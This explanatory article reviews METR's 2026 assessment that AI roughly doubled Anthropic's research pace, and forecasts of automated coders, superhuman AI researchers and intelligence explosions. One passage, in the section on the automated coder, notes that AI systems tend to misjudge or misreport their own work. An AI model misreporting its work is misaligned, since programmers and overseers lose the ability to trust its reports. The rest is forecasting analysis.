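At Anthropic, a leading AI company, progress on such an index has probably departed from a straight line. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

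METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably to cause such an acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about the assessment.

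### How did METR measure the speed-up?

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff also studied internal data on test scores, training efficiency, computing power, headcount and the use of AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

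The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

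The estimated acceleration also depends on the period used for comparison. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the measured one, the 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.5-fold. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so a model could gain many points without getting much better at choosing experiments. However, METR found signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and evidence that the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness.

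Outsiders could not have made this measurement, because some of the fastest progress was in models that Anthropic hadn't released. In the system card (technical document) for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. thezvi thinks that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its earlier rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

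Three of those models finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So a company can finish new models more often than every three months, even if each one takes that long to train. But the runs may have overlapped, and a run that starts before the previous one ends can't use everything learned from it, so the three models may not represent three full rounds of self-improvement.

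Revenue is a poor substitute for measurements from inside AI companies. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But this total would speed up even if OpenAI and Anthropic each kept growing at the same rate, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic made up a growing share of the total.

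### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Computing power kept growing, but no faster than before. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The next table repeats this calculation across METR's range, assuming that the effects of the different causes add together.

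| Overall pace compared with before | Pace from AI alone, if AI caused half the increase | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 |

AI has doubled the pace by itself only near the top of the range. METR's central figures fall a little short of that.

Human researchers probably deserve more of the credit for the start of the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. It quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". A few good human ideas can therefore produce the same rise in test scores as the start of a self-improvement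 loop.

AI assistance probably gave those researchers more time to have ideas, which makes the 80% even harder to determine precisely. If a researcher has an idea while Claude runs the experiments, records of who wrote the code can't show how much later the idea would have come without Claude.

### What did Anthropic keep secret?

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed material.

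METR says that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it wouldn't have settled the question. Its own staff disagreed, and the twofold estimate is the view of most of those who worked on the project. But readers can't weigh the interpretations themselves, and METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report had been more cautious, describing the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version, which METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed twofold. METR calculated that one of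 Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The complaint about wording is fair, but 1.97 is well within the error of any of these methods. Anthropic's next public figure, in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, which is compatible with both accounts.

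The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After reading the assessment and the policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company seemed to have crossed it already. Whether it has depends largely on whether the policy counts the whole acceleration or only the part that AI caused. Using METR's central figures, the whole acceleration is about 1.9 and the part caused by AI is about 1.7.

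Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show others how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His argument is reasonable, but the same details would also reveal which bottlenecks AI has removed.

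### Why do staff report much larger gains?

In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, staff who used the company's most capable unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

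Both numbers could still be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 45% of the work twelvefold, and the rest not at all, makes the whole about 1.7 times as fast. Staff may be thinking of the tasks on which they use Claude most, while the company also has to wait for experiments, meetings and decisions.

People also do more of whatever has become easy. Someone who used to make one chart a day and now makes 12 might honestly report a twelvefold gain, although the last 11 add little. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in the survey of technical workers that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The median reported gain from AI was threefold in speed but only 1.4-fold to twofold in the value of the work. Asked the same question about different dates, workers estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and expected a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027.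 METR found the answers broadly consistent with one another but gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the gains.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier report of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking, writing and meetings, in each hour without AI. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that AI is that useful to the company.

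METR had doubts about such surveys even before respondents began giving large estimates. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey the company had used as evidence about the level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. METR now thinks this is roughly what has happened.

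### Does eight times as much code mean faster research?

Programming is the part of the work that has clearly sped up. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

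Thomas Kwa of METR nonetheless thinks the figure is informative. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line of code is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled the total useful output of a researcher at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

A simplified calculation, which isn't Kwa's own, shows why the models agree. Suppose a researcher spent a share s of the working day on coding before AI, coding then became a times faster, and the researcher now divides the day in the best possible way. With an elasticity of substitution σ between coding and other work, total output rises by a factor of

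Y = [s × a^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(1/(σ−1))

and the amount of code rises by a^σ × Y^(1−σ). When σ is 1, these become a^s and a. Setting the rise in code to eightfold gives the following values of Y:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 75% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The elasticity of substitution between code and other work (σ) hardly affects the final result here, although it usually matters in this debate. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to produce much more of it, so an eightfold rise means that coding must have become extremely fast. If researchers spend half the day coding, it would have to be about 23 times faster if σ is 0.5, but only about five times faster if σ is 2. A given coding speedup also raises total output less when σ is low, so the two cases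 give almost the same result.

The result depends much more on how much of their time people used to spend coding and the value of the extra code. If coding took up a quarter of the day, the gain is below twofold. If it took up half the day but each new line is worth only half as much, the eightfold rise in code is a fourfold rise in value, and the gain is exactly twofold when σ is 1.

In a discussion of Kwa's post, one reader pointed out that if other work were a strict bottleneck and took up half the day, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the code adds little. Another possibility raised in the discussion is that companies can now test more product ideas at less cost, but find good ones about as often as before.

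Anthropic has already described one new limit, the time people need to review AI-written code. Automatic tests don't remove the need for this review. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's figures partly avoid this problem because they count only code that it accepted. But they don't measure how long changes wait for review or how often engineers later undo them, and both would need to stay low for faster coding to speed up the research.

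A large productivity gain for individual researchers produces a smaller gain for the company, because researchers share a limited supply of chips. If labour has a weight of 0.41 in research effort, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggested, a 2.8-fold productivity gain for every researcher raises research effort about 1.5-fold. That is close to METR's estimate of AI's effect, although the weight comes from another company and is two years old.

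### Which work do people still have to do?

AI is now good at reproducing published research. On CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a paper and must rerun them to confirm the results. Anthropic says that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. For each of these papers, though, someone else had already chosen the question and shown that it had an answer.

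Anthropic also tries to measure who directs the work. According to its R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result could depend on how those models classify work as "led" by Claude.

If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the resulting speedup to about 1.35 times. For all the work to go 1.7 times as fast, AI would also have to help people do the other 74% about 1.26 times as fast. This fits reasonably well with what Anthropic staff told METR, which is that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

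In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Here too, people still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

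That figure covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks that failed even with human help. It also suggests that longer projects would be difficult to automate. If an agent needed help on half of its tasks, and the tasks were independent, it would complete four in a row unaided only about 6% of the time. In practice, tasks within a project are related, so an agent that has understood the project may continue to do well and one that has misunderstood it may keep failing. Still, a company with thousands of such agents could have too few people to help them all.

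According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training without people. Its research taste may not be good enough, or it may still be too unreliable to work alone on experiments that cost millions of dollars. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because better checking might fix unreliability but wouldn't help an AI choose a more promising question.

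### Did METR find a bottleneck?

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders can't tell which of the four came closest to being a bottleneck.

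The finding makes an imminent stall less likely, and it counts against the view that fixed habits or scarce experiments had already stopped AI assistance from bringing further gains. It is weaker evidence that a more capable AI can get around a bottleneck, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would have to make progress without more chips, and a company that buys more every few months may never find out how well its systems would do that.

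The pace of progress could also have doubled without continuing to rise. If AI assistance had given Anthropic a single lasting boost, the company would make about two years' worth of progress at the old pace in each of the next two years. If each improvement in AI kept increasing the pace, it would make more than that next year. Under the formula for a loop that can't sustain itself, a loop strength of only about 0.4 could eventually make progress 1.7 times as fast. The actual strength could be higher if the latest models haven't yet had their full effect.

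METR nevertheless sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration, because it found neither clear bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns. Twelve months of data can barely distinguish a single boost from a rising pace, especially when the estimate for the whole period ranges from 1.3 to 3. It would help to repeat the measurement with the same index and baseline, and to record how much computing power the research used. If the pace kept rising while the supply of chips grew more slowly, that would be much better evidence that AI itself was removing the limits.

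## What do bottlenecks imply for forecasts of when superhuman AI arrives?

Forecasters have to estimate when superhuman AI will arrive even though METR's data couldn't show whether Anthropic had received a single lasting boost or would keep speeding up. Their estimates can shift by years depending on whether they give a bottleneck its own stage in a model, express it as a number in an equation, add a few months for it, or leave it out.

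### Stages in the AI Futures Project's model

The best-known model of this kind is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It covers AI research from today to superintelligence (defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), and the bottleneck changes along the way.

At first the bottleneck is programming. AI takes over more and more of it until a company has an automated coder, which in this model means the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

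Research taste is the next bottleneck, because a company with plenty of code still has to choose its experiments well. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, a threshold that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI.

After that comes the last stage, which ends with superintelligence. People no longer slow the research in this stage, but a shortage of computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas still can.

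In December 2025, the model's typical simulation took about five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence, using the values that co-author Eli Lifland thought most likely. Lifland himself forecast two years for this step, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, forecast a year and a half. Lifland has since explained that he expects a faster intelligence explosion than the model predicts mainly because AI would also speed up chip design and production.

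The time needed to reach superhuman AI depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. In August 2026, Lifland estimated that the best human researchers' taste was about four times as valuable as a typical researcher's. An AI with taste that good could make far more progress with the same experiments, which would partly make up for a shortage of chips. In 38% of the simulations that used his earlier parameter values, improvements in taste alone were enough to keep progress accelerating.

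The AI Futures Project has added bottlenecks to its model over time. These corrections are sensible, but their sizes are guesses. In August, the project added the time needed to train each new AI model, which made very fast explosions less likely. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, worried that real research has more sequential steps than any tidy model includes, so he gave a 25% chance that something would stop AI from advancing from automated coder to top-expert level in under six months. Lifland added a little time for data shortages.

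### How far away is the automated coder?

The forecasters' favourite method for dating the automated coder uses coding uplift, the number of times faster that AI makes a company's programmers. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, so

months remaining = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ is the uplift an automated coder would give, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's best guesses in August were U₀ = 2, U₁ = 20 and D = 5, which put the automated coder about 21 months away, in the spring of 2028. The table varies these one at a time, mostly using other values the forecasters discuss.

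| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift from an automated coder | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, but going from the lowest to the highest estimate of today's uplift moves the date by more than two and a half years. The lowest estimate, 1.04, comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the gain, and Kokotajlo treated it as roughly a lower bound. The highest, 4, was the average in an Anthropic staff survey.

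A steady doubling time also assumes that no bottleneck gets tighter. One that might, according to Halstead, is AI systems' tendency to misjudge or misreport their own work, which makes them less useful to programmers. If this tendency declines more slowly than technical skill improves, the uplift could level off while the systems keep getting better at writing code.

### Why did the dates move in 2026?

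At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, those dates had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizon, and both men shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months.

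Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how much was left to do. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut that to one year. Nobody has measured the right value, so part of the change in his forecast came from a new judgement about the size of the remaining bottleneck.

The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's. Methods based on coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

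They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even with Kokotajlo's values, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
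| Extend the growth in research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gains that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely mostly on data about one company. The first four methods extend recent trends, so their dates would be too early if a new bottleneck appeared. They also leave out any extra speed from further automation, which would make their dates too late.

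The February date comes from keeping only the few simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up. In those simulations, AI already has good research taste, typically equal to a median human researcher's by September 2026. If faster coding caused more of the real speed-up than the model allows, taste may still be a severe bottleneck, and February would be much too soon. Lifland and colleagues tried to find what their model had got wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

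At the low end of METR's uncertainty range, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.24-fold. One of the project's calculations assumes that the speed-up was already 1.2-fold in May, so it might have barely increased since then.

The forecasters had disagreed for years. In a discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for top-expert AI hadn't converged, even though Kokotajlo's was now less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. A single assessment then led both men to forecast the superhuman AI researcher for 2027, though outsiders can't examine most of its evidence. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that METR's report "is missing too much".

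Others who take the same evidence seriously are less sure of the date. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within the next year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it already has mathematics. But mathematics may be a poor guide to the timing, because proofs don't need experiments.

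### How fast would progress be after automation?

Davidson and Houlden leave the start date open and estimate what happens once AI can do all AI research. They assume the 900-fold increase in cognitive labour from Forethought's interviews, and a fixed stock of chips. Their simulation draws random values for three main parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
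| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the software ceiling | 6 to 16 factors of ten | About 10 |

The first parameter sets the length of the first doubling of software. After that,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p allows for AI researchers getting in one another's way. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling, so it drops below 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings, where r₀ is its starting value. If r starts at 1.2, this happens only a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Progress then slows, though it may still be far faster than today's.

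The simulation gives these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | In a year or less | In four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

These are years of total progress, and recently half of that progress has come from better software and half from more computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, all of it has to come from software, so three years of total progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

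The one-year results are almost the same without any acceleration after the initial jump. At a constant pace, six years of software progress in one year requires at least a sixfold jump, and twenty years requires at least a twentyfold jump. If every doubling between 2 and 32 is equally likely, the chances are about 60% and 17%. The four-month results depend more on acceleration, because ten years of progress in four months would require software to improve 60 times as fast as it does now, which is possible only if the pace keeps rising after the jump.

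Whether AI makes three years of progress in one year therefore depends mainly on how much computing power limits the initial speed-up. The evidence on the size of that speed-up is mostly opinion. The five researchers Forethought interviewed guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of 5, which corresponds to software improving 10 times as fast. When the same researchers considered each source of improvement separately, their answers implied 28 times.

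The equation for research effort also has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so more labour can always raise the pace. If the elasticity were instead about 0.7, as estimated for manufacturing, and the inputs had equal weights, the pace could not exceed 5.7 times today's. Making three years of progress in one year would then be just out of reach, unless better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs.

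Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. The model also assumes that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. They still think it supports an intermediate view, in which automation could easily make progress more than three times as fast for a year, but wouldn't make it 30 times as fast without a radically new kind of AI.

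### What do other researchers expect?

Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, review the main bottlenecks and conclude that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence. They don't think diminishing returns would prevent one, though they say this conclusion relies on limited data and simplified models. They find the evidence on computing power mixed. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and they lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

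Their only specific date for automation comes from what they call tentative extrapolations, which suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take months. They say people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. They give no date for superhuman AI, which seems right, because the mid-2028 estimate covers only when a stage might begin, not the bottlenecks after it.

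For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI would first help people code, then do parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. One professor expected that at this point "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do all they could to remove people from the process.

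The researchers agreed much less about what would come after that, or when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Company researchers can see more of the latest systems, but they also have reasons to believe in what they are building, so the split alone doesn't show who is right. The sample also leans towards people already interested in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations and an AI safety programme.

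Half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep for internal use any AI that could speed up AI research. Ten of the 25 mentioned limited computing power as a reason, because chips can't run research while they are serving customers. A chip shortage could therefore delay a powerful model's public release without delaying its development, and people who track progress by public releases would learn of the model late.

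Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. This record is a reason to take early dates seriously, but the 18 months included no long stall, so they can't show how long one would last.

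### Why do stalls matter more than bursts?

If AI eventually gets past each bottleneck, the time until superhuman AI arrives is the sum of the stretches of fast progress and the stalls. Suppose the fast stretches total 12 months and the stalls total 48. Doubling the speed of progress during the fast stretches would bring the arrival date forward by six months, while halving the stalls would bring it forward by two years. Much of the work on intelligence explosions focuses on estimating the speed of the fast stretches, which in this example affects the date much less than the length of the stalls does.

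Stalls are also harder to predict, because their length depends on the fraction of its speed the AI keeps, which forecasters rarely know even roughly. In the earlier example of an AI stuck at a hard problem, lowering that fraction from a fifth to a twentieth raised the time it needed from ten months to 40.

Uncertainty about a single stall can make a median date misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance that AI will avoid a long stall and become superhuman in 2028, and a 45% chance that a stall will delay it until 2040. The median is 2028. If a disappointing result lowers the chance of avoiding the stall to 45%, the median moves to 2040, though the forecaster's probabilities have changed by only ten percentage points. Two forecasters' median dates can therefore differ by a decade because they disagree slightly about one bottleneck.

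Forecasts are more informative when they give the chance of arrival by several dates. In August, Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought those figures were too confident.

Superhuman AI could also arrive years after automation starts, as in the December 2025 forecasts. A company could announce that AI writes all its code, then wait years for AI's research taste or experiments to catch up. After METR's assessment, the forecasters think the gap could be much shorter, because they now believe AI's research taste is already further along.

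An early slowdown wouldn't be strong evidence against a later explosion. Suppose a forecaster gives an explosion a 50% chance. They expect an early, year-long slowdown in 50% of the cases where an explosion eventually comes and in 80% of the cases where it never does. Seeing such a slowdown should lower their estimate to about 38%. The estimate should fall further if the slowdown lasts longer than most temporary ones would. Similarly, an early burst of progress wouldn't be strong evidence that an explosion will follow.

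### Could "every slowdown is temporary" excuse any result?

Someone who expects bursts and stalls can explain almost any graph of AI progress. They can say that a bottleneck has given way when progress speeds up, and that AI hasn't got past the next one yet when it slows. Yudkowsky's 1998 description of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" gave no dates, so no stall could have proved it wrong. Sceptics can make the same mistake by calling every acceleration a one-off gain.

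In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their detailed scenario with events and estimated that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the explosion they had described for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They deserve credit for making checkable predictions with dates. But forecasters can always keep a scenario by delaying its dates, so it would help if they said in advance how slow progress would have to be for them to abandon it.

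The choice of measure can also change the result. In August, the project judged that AI was progressing about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In November, it said that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. Both statements could be true, because the first covers many kinds of progress and the second covers only one. But a forecaster who chose between the measures afterwards could claim success either way.

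To test the staged view fairly, forecasters would have to name the bottleneck beforehand and say how much more capable AI must become to remove it. For example, a forecaster who believes that general capability will eventually bring good research taste could predict that AI will choose experiments as well as a company's best researchers before scores on the Epoch index rise another 30 points. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that scores were rising by about 15 points a year, so a 30-point rise would take about two years at that rate. If scores rose that far and people still chose nearly all the important experiments because they did it better, research taste would have remained a bottleneck despite a large gain in general capability. That would be strong evidence against the staged view, at least for research taste.

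The view would also be less plausible if AI systems kept improving on tests but not at the work that holds research back. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks something like this is happening. He reports that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. He attributes the gap to automatically scored tests, which favour neat problems over the messier ones in real work.

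This is some of the best evidence against the fast forecasts, because it comes from work inside an AI company. But it covers only about four months, and task length isn't the same as research taste. It also doesn't conflict directly with METR's finding at Anthropic, which concerned well-specified tasks. Progress on such tasks could become twice as fast while progress on messy research hardly changed. If the gap between the two kept widening for another two years, it would be hard to keep calling it temporary.

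The strongest evidence for the staged view would be an AI getting past a bottleneck that people had named in advance, without extra chips or new ideas from human researchers. An early hint of this comes from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group. In preliminary results that Halstead mentioned in August, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But the group hadn't published the results, and the most important research choices often can't be checked for months. A better test would be to give AI systems and experienced researchers the same computing power, let each choose their own experiments, and compare the models they produce.

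The forecasts for 2027 are also a partial test, because they are specific and their dates are near. But they apply only if companies go as fast as they can. If companies or governments deliberately slowed development and there was no superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028, we would learn little about whether AI could have got past its bottlenecks.
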